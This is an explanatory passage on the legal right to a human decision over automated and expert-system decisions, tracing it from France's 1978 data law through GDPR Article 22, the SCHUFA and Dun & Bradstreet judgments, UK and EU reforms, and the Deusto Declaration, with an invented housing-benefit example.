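# The right to a final human say over algorithmic and expert-system decisions: origins and policy

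## What a right to a final human say means

A right to a final human say is the claim that a person, not a machine, should have the last word on a decision that affects someone. It comes up where software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or bail. Lawyers more often call it a "right to a human decision". The paper *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed one. The international lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), found that legal texts vary in which decisions they cover and how much the human must do. Some contain a ban, others an opt-out or a right of appeal.

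Lawmakers' reasons for the right, according to Shany's survey, include fears of arbitrary or discriminatory results, the lack of anyone to hold to account, and the affront to dignity when an authority deals with a person's data instead of the person. The law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined four possible justifications and concluded that none supports a general right. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In one of his examples, the city of Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave way to community pressure and returned to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

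Some versions of the claim use the word "expert". The 2018 Deusto Declaration asks for a "last human instance" in the decisions of expert systems, and *The Right to Have Digital Rights in Smart Cities* (Calzada, 2021) lists a right to last human oversight in "expert-based" decision-making. The word could refer to a kind of software or to human specialists, and who gets protection depends on which is meant.

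### Rules, scores and advice

An expert system is software that applies rules taken from specialists to draw conclusions that a specialist would otherwise draw. Its knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules, and its inference engine applies the rules to the facts. Early examples from Stanford University were DENDRAL, for identifying unknown organic molecules, and MYCIN, for diagnosing infections. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) states that the designers of such systems tried to minimise human intervention, which they saw as inefficient or inconsistent. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023) recounts that governments took up automated decision-making in the mid-1980s, often with rules drawn from legislation. The name "expert system" went out of fashion in the 1990s, but software companies still use the technique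 in products they sell as rule engines.

An invented case shows how it works. A city pays housing benefit, and its benefits lawyers and senior caseworkers have written down four rules:

- If monthly income is below €1,600, the household has a low income.
- If rent is more than 30% of income, the household is overburdened.
- If the household has a low income and is overburdened, it qualifies.
- If it qualifies, the city pays half of the rent above the 30% mark.

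Ms Varga earns €1,400 a month and pays €700 in rent. The inference engine starts from those two facts, finds a rule whose "if" part is true, adds the conclusion to its facts and searches again, a method programmers call forward chaining. Her income is below €1,600, so she has a low income. Her rent is more than 30 per cent of her income, or €420, so she is overburdened. She therefore qualifies, and the city owes her half of the €280 excess, or €140 a month. The engine can also print the chain of rules it used, so a caseworker or a court can check them.

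Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams, who study automation and the rule of law, distinguish pre-programmed rules from rules that software derives from historic data. A statistical score uses the second kind. Suppose the city trains a model on 20,000 old files to predict which awards will later turn out to be overpayments. The training procedure finds features that were associated with overpayment in the past and gives each a weight, so no specialist writes a rule. The model then gives each new file a score from 0 to 100, and the city treats 70 or more as grounds for refusal.

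Fejes and Futó (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, prefer expert systems for administrative decisions because officials must justify those decisions in detail, and they describe machine learning as a black box. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that rules always give the same output for the same input. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a fixed statistical model normally does the same. If the city retrains the model, however, the same case can score 65 one year and 72 the next.

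Either technique can be used for decision support, in which the software gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Durham Constabulary in England used such a tool to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the recommendation, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The EDPS, the EU's own data protection authority, classes decision support as partial automation.

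### One application, decided four ways

In a variation of this example, the income data contain a mistake. Last month Ms Varga's employer refunded €300 of travel costs. The payroll feed that supplies the city's software adds the refund to her wages and reports an income of €1,700. Under the city's policy a refund is not income, so she should still receive €140.

Suppose first that the rules decide alone. At €1,700, her income no longer counts as low, so the rule on qualifying never applies and the software sends a refusal without anyone at the city reading her file. People still shaped the outcome when they chose the €1,600 limit and connected the payroll feed. Huq argues that disputes about human decisions are really about when people take part, since they always take part at some point.

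In another version of the city, the model counts the sudden jump in income as a warning sign and gives the file a score of 78. A general caseworker has to clear 120 files in an eight-hour day, so she has four minutes for each. She sees "78, refuse" on the file and signs off on the score.

A more cautious city sends the file to a panel of specialists: a housing officer, a social worker and a benefits lawyer. They have twenty minutes and can see the payslip as well as the score of 78. The lawyer notices the refund, and the panel awards €140. The same panel could also decide without any software, using the payslip and the tenancy agreement. It would probably award €140 again, although a tired panel can also misread a payslip.

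Which of these would a right to a last human say over "expert" decisions cover?

| How the city decides | "Expert" means a rule-based expert system | "Expert" means any software doing a specialist's work | "Expert" means a human specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caseworker signs off a score | No | Yes, if decision support counts | No |
| Panel with a score | No | Yes, if decision support counts | Yes |
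| Panel without software | No | No | Yes |

The strict technical reading protects Ms Varga from the software that is easiest to explain, but not from the score. The reading about human specialists has a different problem. A panel that uses no software is already made up of humans, so a "last human" could only mean someone above the specialists, such as a judge or an elected councillor. That is a claim about the power of professionals, and it would arise even without computers.

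The signed-off score is the hardest case under any reading. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by its causal role. A person is a "gate" if no decision can take effect without them, and a "switch" if the system runs by default but the person can stop or change it. The caseworker is a gate, since no refusal is issued without their signature. Yet the EDPS considers that where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Both descriptions are right, and Baum and Laux say that the causal position is not enough without the information, capacity and authority to use it. Much of the law depends on whether the person has real influence on the outcome, because data protection rules usually apply to solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person does.

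### Five forms of the claim

A demand for a final human say may mean any of five things. The legal literature mostly discusses bans, opt-outs and appeals. Policy documents also call for human supervision of the system while it is in use, and for a person to be accountable for the result.

A ban forbids the city to let software decide. Ms Varga does not have to know about the ban or request anything, so of the forms that guarantee her a human decision, it requires the least of her. Its scope depends on the wording. A ban on decisions without human involvement stops the city from letting the rules decide alone but permits a score that a person signs off. A ban on any use of machines in housing decisions would permit only the panel that uses no software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20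 restrict "solely" automated decisions. He warns that nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction under the letter of those laws.

A right to opt out lets Ms Varga choose, before the city decides, to have a person handle her file from the start. The city must therefore keep staff who can do the work unaided. Applicants who do not opt out are no better off than before.

In human review on request, a person re-examines a decision after the refusal and can change it. This is attractive to an authority because it has to reopen only the files that people complain about. Green objects to it for much the same reason, since the burden falls on people whom the decision has already harmed, and many of them have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask.

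Human oversight is the authority's own task. A person supervises the system while it is in use and can disregard, override or stop it. Whether this helps Ms Varga depends on when the supervisor acts. A supervisor who can hold back refusals before they go out may save her benefit. One who audits the week's decisions every Friday may get the payroll feed repaired for next month's applicants, but too late to change her own refusal, which has already taken effect. Baum and Laux count both as oversight positions. Ms Varga may also have no right to oversight that she can invoke, if the rule places a duty on the city without giving applicants a matching right.

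A person can be responsible for a fully automated decision. The head of the housing department, for example, can answer for a refusal that no one read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter test, that the system's behaviour must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. The book's example of failure is an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When people were denied food there, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility. People can also hold the wrong person responsible. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology. The city would be using the caseworker who has four minutes per file in this way if it disciplined her and left the payroll feed unchanged.

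Policies also differ in how much human effort they require. Of the other documents in Green's survey, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but they broadly call for a reviewer who can disagree with the software, understands how it works and weighs the other evidence.

### Knowing about the algorithm, and answering for it

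Algorithmic transparency means disclosing that an algorithm is used, what it does and which factors drive its results. Algorithmic accountability means having rules on who must answer for those results and how others can hold that person or body to account. A city can have either without the other, though writers sometimes treat the terms as interchangeable. For example, it could publish the model's inputs and the threshold of 70 without requiring any official to correct mistakes, or it could compensate every wrongly refused tenant while keeping the model secret.

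Opting out and asking for review both depend on basic transparency. Suppose the city tells Ms Varga only that she "does not meet the income conditions". She will probably assume that an official looked at her payslip and found her income too high. She then has no reason to ask for a human decision, because she thinks a human has already made it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) treats transparency as a precondition of the right to contest, because people must know both that they face an automated decision and that they may challenge it.

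If, in a hypothetical year, the city refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them because of misread refunds, and one refused applicant in ten asks for review, then about five of the 50 will reach a reviewer. This assumes that wrongly refused applicants ask for review as often as everyone else. The other 45 lose their benefit unless someone at the city has a duty to find and fix the fault, which is a matter of accountability.

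Suppose Ms Varga does ask, and the reviewer sees only "78, refuse" beside a payslip for €1,400 in wages. The reviewer cannot tell that the model used an income of €1,700, and may suppose that the score reflects something the payslip does not show. A conscientious reviewer could ignore the score and decide the case afresh, which would help Ms Varga but leave the error in the feed. In the rule-based version of the case, the reviewer sees "recorded income €1,700, limit €1,600" and can put it right in a minute.

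Huq retells a real case with the same structure. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake surfaced only when one person bothered to check the result.

For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS sees clear advantages in rule-based systems and decision trees, because a reviewer can follow them. For more complex models, some techniques estimate which factors pushed a score up or down. These techniques have limits, and some researchers have found that explanations can make people rely on a system more than they should. That would worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much even when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this bias in experiments.

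Reasons are also only one of four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer also needs a technical means to override the system, the freedom to use it, and intentions that fit the job. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the automated results and understood them well enough to do so, but management had told them to put throughput ahead of accuracy.

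## The French law of 1978 and Article 22 of the GDPR

The claim to a final human say first took legal form in France. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the European rules on automated decisions to sections 2 and 3 of a French data processing law of 1978. Very few countries had similar rules before 1995.

The law followed a public outcry. Early in 1974 the French press attacked several government computing plans, among them SAFARI, which would have used a single identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister barred departments from linking more files without permission, and the government appointed a commission of mostly senior judges and lawyers to propose safeguards.

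The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's liberties, but it worried about the years ahead, especially because computers had a reputation for never making mistakes. The commission wrote that a computer can detect contradictions in data but cannot be astonished by false data or slanted reasoning. It expected that people would still treat the results as authoritative, and that whoever had used the computer would usually have an interest in letting them. The commission also thought that computing sorts people into categories and misses whatever depends on feeling, finesse or morality.

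It considered computers useful where a person consults them to prepare a decision and really exercises judgement before making it. It made an exception for decisions that have to be automatic, and it saw little danger in payroll software, which applies precise rules to objective data.

In one passage, the commission discussed complex planning models, such as those for transport systems. It observed that the official who is formally responsible can seldom analyse such a model and can challenge it only with common sense, so power passes to the specialists who built it. The commission wanted these specialists to disclose their data, their sources and the reasoning behind their programs.

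### Courts, offices and banks in the 1978 law

Parliament adopted the final text on 21 December 1977. Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains two rules:

- A court decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour may not have as its basis automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality.
- An administrative or private decision of the same kind may not have such processing as its sole basis.

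Suppose that in 1980 a program had compiled a personality profile of a man from his files and labelled him unreliable. Under the 1978 law, a judge deciding whether to release him could not base the decision on that label, even alongside other evidence. A bank could refuse him a loan largely because of the label, as long as the manager also relied on something else, such as his payslips. The law set no minimum weight for that other evidence.

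The reasons people gave at the time do not explain this difference. The commission's remarks on human judgement apply to an official or a bank manager as much as to a judge. A bill tabled in the Sénat in October 1977 also warned in general terms against forming a stereotyped image of a person from computing alone. Parliament may have reasoned that people go to court to challenge what an office or a bank has done to them, and that if the judge relied on the same profile, nobody would look at the person afresh, but this is a guess.

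Both provisions are narrow, because they cover only assessments of behaviour and only processing that defines a profile or personality. The city refused Ms Varga housing benefit, for example, because its payroll feed had counted a €300 refund as wages. If the four rules decide alone, Article 2 would probably not protect her, since comparing an income with a limit of €1,600 is hardly an assessment of behaviour. The overpayment score of 78 is closer to such an assessment, but the city could point to the caseworker's signature and deny that the score was the sole basis for the decision.

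Article 3 would have helped her more. It gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results someone invokes against them. It has no "sole basis" condition and is not confined to profiles. Ms Varga could have demanded the recorded income of €1,700 and the limit, then produced her payslip. The commission had argued for something similar in a chapter on disputing the "truths" that come out of computers. It wanted organisations to archive the steps of the processing as well as the data, so people could check them later.

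The law also created a supervisory authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Unless a statute authorised the processing, a public body needed the CNIL's reasoned opinion before processing personal data by computer. If the opinion was unfavourable, the body could proceed only by decree with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Private organisations had to declare their processing. The CNIL had to keep a public list of these operations, a forerunner of today's algorithm registers, giving the purpose of each and the office where people could ask for their data. When someone disputed the data held about them, the organisation normally had to prove that it was correct. According to the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980), the law was fully in force from 1 January 1980.

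### What the 1995 directive took over

The European Community's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to adopt a version of the French rule. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. According to Bygrave, the right applies under four conditions: a decision must have been made, it must have legal effects for the person or affect them significantly, it must be based solely on automated processing, and the processing must be intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct.

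The drafters kept the French "sole basis" test and the link to profiles but dropped the stricter rule for courts. Article 3 of the French law also had a successor, a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions. Bygrave concluded from that right that an organisation has to document the process, because it can explain the logic only if its own staff understand it.

The European Commission, which drafted the directive, gave two main reasons for Article 15. In 1990 it wrote that people lose the capacity to influence powerful institutions that decide solely on the basis of a "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, "and even expert systems", and abdicate responsibility, because the output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". The Commission used "expert systems" to mean software,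 and it was describing what psychologists call automation bias.

The rule fits the first reason better than the second. If any human involvement takes a decision outside Article 15, the article doesn't cover the official who defers to the computer, who was the person the Commission was worried about. Bygrave's reading of "solely" solves this problem. He argued that the word, taken literally, would leave the article with no practical effect, because people write every program. He thought it should instead cover cases where nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome, including those where an official formally signs a result that no one has assessed.

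The Commission gave examples of how the rule would apply. An employer could not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. The rule did not cover a cash dispenser that refused to pay out because the customer had exceeded a credit limit, since this defined no personality profile. A bank could approve loans automatically based on a score, but if the score was negative, it had to protect the applicant, for example by delaying its final answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

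The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission declined, because a job-seeker and an employer are not on equal terms. The final directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, both subject to safeguards, but not for consent.

Bygrave also noted that a person might gain little by invoking the right. The organisation would have to critically review the criteria behind the automated decision, but it would not have to change them or add others. The directive also did not settle whether states had to ban such decisions. A state could ban them, or it could give people a right to object and allow the decisions when nobody objected.

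### Article 22 step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive on 25 May 2018 and applies directly in all member states. Its rule on automated decisions is in Article 22. Whether the article helps Ms Varga depends on when it applies, what exceptions it allows and what safeguards it requires, considered in that order.

Article 22 applies to a decision based solely on automated processing, "including profiling", that has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. This wording no longer requires a profile, so Article 22 covers the automatic refusal under the four rules, which the French law of 1978 probably did not. The refusal's effect is also serious enough, because the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's national data protection authorities,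 give the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect.

The word "solely" is harder to apply. The Article 29 Working Party said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by adding a token human. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The caseworker with four minutes per file has the authority, but it is doubtful that she considers all the data. If she routinely follows the score, the decision is still solely automated.

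Article 22 then allows such decisions in three situations:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed, which is the exception that the Commission had refused to make in 1992.

The working party read "necessary" narrowly, so that an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if it could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases it needs suitable safeguards.

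When an organisation relies on the exception for contracts or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, which amounts to human review on request. But Ms Varga has no contract with the city, and a public authority will normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. For that exception, the article leaves the safeguards to the legislature and does not list human intervention. The regulation's preamble does, and the EU's Court of Justice relied on it in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment to hold that national laws must also provide for human intervention.

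In 2014 the Conseil d'État recommended confirming that human intervention in a decision must be real and not merely formal, and a deputy in the Assemblée nationale asked the government what it intended to do about this. The act that the Assemblée nationale adopted in 2018 to adapt the 1978 law to the GDPR used the legal exception to let French public authorities make fully automated individual decisions on certain conditions. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked in their case. It may not use sensitive data, and it may not decide an administrative appeal by automated means alone.

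The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld these provisions in June 2018 but added a limit. An authority may not use an algorithm that can revise its own rules as the sole basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates the changes. A fixed set of rules, like the four in the housing benefit example, would meet this condition, but a model that retrains itself on new files would meet it only if someone checked each new version.

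The special rule for courts also survived, so forty years after the original law, French judges were still under a stricter rule than French banks. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) repeated the old division for police and criminal justice data. A court decision may not be based even partly on processing that evaluates someone's personality, and other decisions may not be based solely on it.

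### A ban or a right to invoke

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 restricts automated decisions when nobody complains. Some read it as a right that a person must invoke, because its first paragraph gives each person "the right not to be subject to" an automated decision, and it stands in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. On this reading, a city could let its software refuse applications until an applicant protested. The EU's parallel directive on police data strengthens the argument, since it requires states to prohibit such decisions, and the drafters could have used the same word in the GDPR.

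The exceptions, however, suggest that the article is a prohibition. An organisation would hardly need explicit consent for automated decisions if it could make them whenever people stayed silent. The Article 29 Working Party therefore treated the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person acts, and Celeste and De Gregorio also call it a prohibition in *Digital Humanism*.

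Whether Article 22 is a right to object or a ban matters most to people who do not know that software decided their case. A right to object protects those who find out in time and have the confidence to write a letter. If the article is a ban, the city needs a valid exception before it sends the first refusal, and a data protection authority can act against it without waiting for Ms Varga to object. The Court of Justice settled the question in SCHUFA, holding that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle and that nobody has to invoke it individually for an infringement to exist.

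Still, the ban has wide exceptions. When one applies, the software may decide, and human review again happens only if the person requests it.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to meet future payment obligations. It sells the scores to banks and other businesses but does not lend money itself.

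A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

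In its judgment of 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice considered the three conditions for Article 22 to apply. It held that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced that result by profiling, so the processing was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

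The judges were worried about a gap in protection. Had they accepted SCHUFA's argument, the company would have had no duty to explain its scores under the rules on automated decisions, because it claimed to make no decisions. The bank would have had such a duty only if its own decision was solely automated, and it normally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. Applicants would have received no explanation from either.

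The ruling largely addresses the fear the Commission expressed in 1992. A bank employee typing "refused" under a low score no longer takes the whole process outside Article 22. A court can look at how the score influences outcomes in practice and treat the earlier, automated step as the decision.

The judgment has considerable limits, however. The Court did not define "draws strongly", and it relied on a finding about German banks that another court might not make about another industry. An outside company might, for example, have supplied the score of 78 to Ms Varga's city. If caseworkers follow such scores in 98 per cent of cases, the judgment's reasoning applies easily, although the case concerned contracts, not benefits. If a panel of specialists departs from the scores in a third of cases, the company has a good argument that the panel makes the decision.

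A scoring company can still rely on one of the three exceptions, so the Court of Justice did not outlaw credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether a German provision on scoring was a valid legal basis, and the Court of Justice left that question to it.

If the score itself counts as the decision, the company that calculated it must provide the human intervention. An employee there can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, so the applicant may have to persuade one person to change the score and then someone at the lender to reconsider the refusal.

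### What the organisation has to explain

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require an organisation to disclose that it makes automated decisions under Article 22 and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data from the person must provide this information at the time of collection. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, as with the employer's payroll feed in Ms Varga's case, and normally allows up to a month. Article 15 gives the person a right to ask for the information at any time.

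Lawyers long argued about how much this phrase requires. Some thought a general description of the system was enough, since only the preamble mentions explaining an individual decision. On that reading, a city could have told every applicant that its model considers income, rent and household size, which would not have helped Ms Varga find the refund.

The case that settled much of the argument concerned a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused to conclude or renew the contract with a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances insufficient. CK asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court eventually ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give meaningful information. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the Vienna authorities decided that the company had already disclosed enough. CK challenged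 this decision before the Vienna administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what an explanation has to contain.

The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a person may require the organisation to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in using their personal data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

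The Court derived this from the safeguards in Article 22. It reasoned that people cannot effectively express their point of view or contest a decision if they do not understand how the organisation reached it, so the right to information amounts to a genuine right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a separate right to an explanation for decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

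If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. Otherwise, as CK's case shows, a company could limit its explanation by deciding for itself what was secret. A national law may not exclude the right to an explanation in every case that involves a business secret.

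An explanation of how different data would have changed the result could work very well for Ms Varga. Much depends on which variation the organisation chooses, and the Court did not prescribe one. If the city writes that it refuses applications scoring 70 or more, and that her score would have been 55 with a recorded income of €1,400 instead of €1,700, she would see at once that the recorded income was wrong. If the city writes instead that two more years at the same address would have brought her score below 70, this may be equally true, but it would give her no hint of the mistake.

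The structure of the GDPR also limits the judgment's effect. The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to automated decisions under Article 22. If the city can show that its caseworker really weighed the evidence, the decision falls outside that article. Ms Varga would keep her right to a copy of her data, including the recorded income, but she could no longer count on an explanation of the score or a second human review under Article 22. A human decision can therefore leave her with fewer data protection rights than an automated one, although she may have an ordinary administrative appeal.

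### When human intervention counts

Much now depends on whether a person's involvement is meaningful. Neither the GDPR nor the two judgments define this in detail, so courts have had to look at working practice. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the taxi platform Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

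In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a tool to help organisations avoid this result. Its questions are grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The tool is not law, but it turns an abstract standard into specific points that a manager can check before a case reaches court.

The questions about people concern what reviewers know, whether they are free to disagree and how much pressure they work under. The caseworker in the housing example is short of time and may also have learned that approving an application against the software's advice leads to awkward conversations with her manager. Training alone will not help her if her workload stays the same.

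Technology and design include what the reviewer sees on the screen. A display that first shows "78, refuse" in red encourages the reviewer to agree. The caseworker would be more likely to find the refund if the screen showed the recorded income beside the payslip, and perhaps if she had to note her own view before the score appeared. She also needs access to facts that the model did not use, because with only its inputs she could repeat the calculation but could hardly correct errors about the person.

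Process covers when the human steps in and what that person may do. Governance makes the organisation responsible for assigning the task, providing the time and testing whether the intervention works. The organisation could, for instance, record how often reviewers depart from the score. A rate near zero is a good reason to look at some files again, but it does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because the software may be right most of the time.

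However good the list of questions, an organisation can answer them all conscientiously and still have reviewers who miss errors. The tool describes the conditions under which a person could influence the outcome. Experiments are needed to show whether people in those conditions correct algorithmic mistakes.

### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first part of Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new text would instead allow organisations to make such decisions only on the three existing grounds of contract, law and consent.

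In one respect the proposal states the Court of Justice's holding in SCHUFA more clearly, since "only where" shows that the organisation needs an exception from the start. The more important change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Under the working party's narrow reading, a bank has trouble showing that automation is necessary if its staff could reasonably assess the loan application. The proposal would remove that obstacle. The applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards, so the change would shift protection from before the decision to after it.

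The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Until they adopt it, the 2016 wording remains the law.

The United Kingdom has already changed its law. After leaving the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which received royal assent on 19 June 2025, replaces that article with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D. They have been in force since 5 February 2026.

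The new rules allow an organisation to make most significant decisions by automated means on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. Strict rules still apply to decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data, such as health data.

In exchange, the organisation must provide safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. It must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender in Manchester can let software refuse a loan on the basis of its legitimate interests and offer a human review to anyone who complains, whereas a lender in Lyon can let software refuse the loan only if the decision falls under one of the three EU exceptions.

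The act also defines a solely automated decision, which the EU text does not, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether there was such involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The government can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. This could settle some of the uncertainty about the four-minute caseworker, but it also allows a minister to lower the standard without a new act of Parliament.

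Green objects to human review on request because it burdens people whom the decision has already harmed. This objection applies fully to the British model.

### Treaty versions

Two treaties also contain the rule. One is Convention 108+, the modernised data protection convention adopted in 2018 by the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The emphasis is on being heard, and an organisation could arguably comply by considering the person's views before the software decides. The convention also gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind processing whose results are applied to them, which is close to Article 3 of the French law. By the end of 2025 the modernised convention had not reached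 the 38 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

The African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection, adopted in Malabo in 2014, has been in force since June 2023. Its wording closely follows Article 15 of the 1995 directive, including the condition that the processing must be intended to evaluate personal aspects, but it states flatly that a person "shall not be subject to" such a decision. Shany treats such legal texts as signs of an emerging human right to a human decision-maker. The convention binds only the states that have ratified it. Because it keeps the condition about personal aspects, it might not cover a refusal like Ms Varga's, which four fixed rules and a wrong income figure produced without any profile of her.

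## The Deusto Declaration and the phrase "expert-based processes"

The University of Deusto, a Jesuit university in Bilbao, issued its *Declaración Deusto Derechos Humanos en Entornos Digitales* six months after the GDPR took effect. The declaration is dated 26 November 2018 and lists 16 digital rights, from a right to be forgotten by search engines to a right to a secure network. The ninth is a right to a last human instance in the decisions of expert systems. The declaration is soft law, so no court can enforce it.

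The Deusto Declaration names no individual drafters. According to *Ética y tecnología*, the University of Deusto's short account of its work on ethics and technology, the university's Centre for Applied Ethics helped write it. The drafters described their outlook as a Christian humanism open to other views and listed six commitments behind the text. The ninth right has no separate justification, but two of these commitments come closest to giving a reason for it. One is that human beings take priority over everything they create, including technology. The other is respect for the whole person against attempts to reduce people to data, which recalls the European Commission's worry in 1990 about decisions based on a "data shadow".

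The preamble calls for a "fourth generation" of human rights. It says the first generation protected citizens from the state, the second added social rights and a decent standard of living, and the third added peace and a healthy environment. The fourth should protect people from "la gestión de la tecnología", the management of technology. The English version, the University of Deusto's *Deusto Declaration Human Rights in Digital Environments*, has "mismanagement" instead. This is a milder complaint because it doesn't cover a scoring system that an authority runs well.

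The university wrote that many researchers were already calling for such rights. *Derechos humanos y digitales universales*, an article from March 2019, also calls, in nearly the same words, for the law to protect people from "the management of technology" through a fourth generation of rights. It is unclear whether one text followed the other or both drew on earlier writing.

Shany describes how a claim usually becomes a human right. Its supporters argue on moral grounds that it is universal and inalienable and imposes duties on others, show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and can point to broad political support. He thinks the right to a human decision is well on its way. Deusto's preamble makes the moral argument but hardly addresses the drawbacks. Huq's main objection to a general right is that a person would sometimes decide worse than the software, and the preamble does not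 cover such cases.

### The ninth right, clause by clause

The right consists of a title and two sentences. The Spanish title refers to a "última instancia humana en las decisiones de sistemas expertos". "Instancia" is a legal term for a level at which courts hear a case, so the title suggests an appeal to a person after the software has decided. But "en última instancia" is also an everyday phrase meaning "ultimately", and the English version uses that sense, giving people a right to be "ultimately supported by an actual person". This is a much weaker right, because a call-centre employee who explains a refusal is supporting the applicant even without the power to change the decision.

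Under the first sentence, everyone has a right that decisions and actions affecting their personal development and their rights not be based exclusively on automated information processing. This right resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but its scope differs in several ways.

The word "actions" in the Deusto Declaration extends the right beyond decisions. If a city's software freezes a housing benefit payment for two weeks while it checks the file, the city could argue that it has not decided anything yet. That argument might succeed under Article 22, but it would not help under Deusto's wording, because the freeze is an action.

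"Information" is also broader than personal data. If software shortens a public library's opening hours because anonymous sensors count few visitors, it uses nobody's personal data, so the GDPR does not apply. The Deusto right could apply, although the drafters probably did not have libraries in mind.

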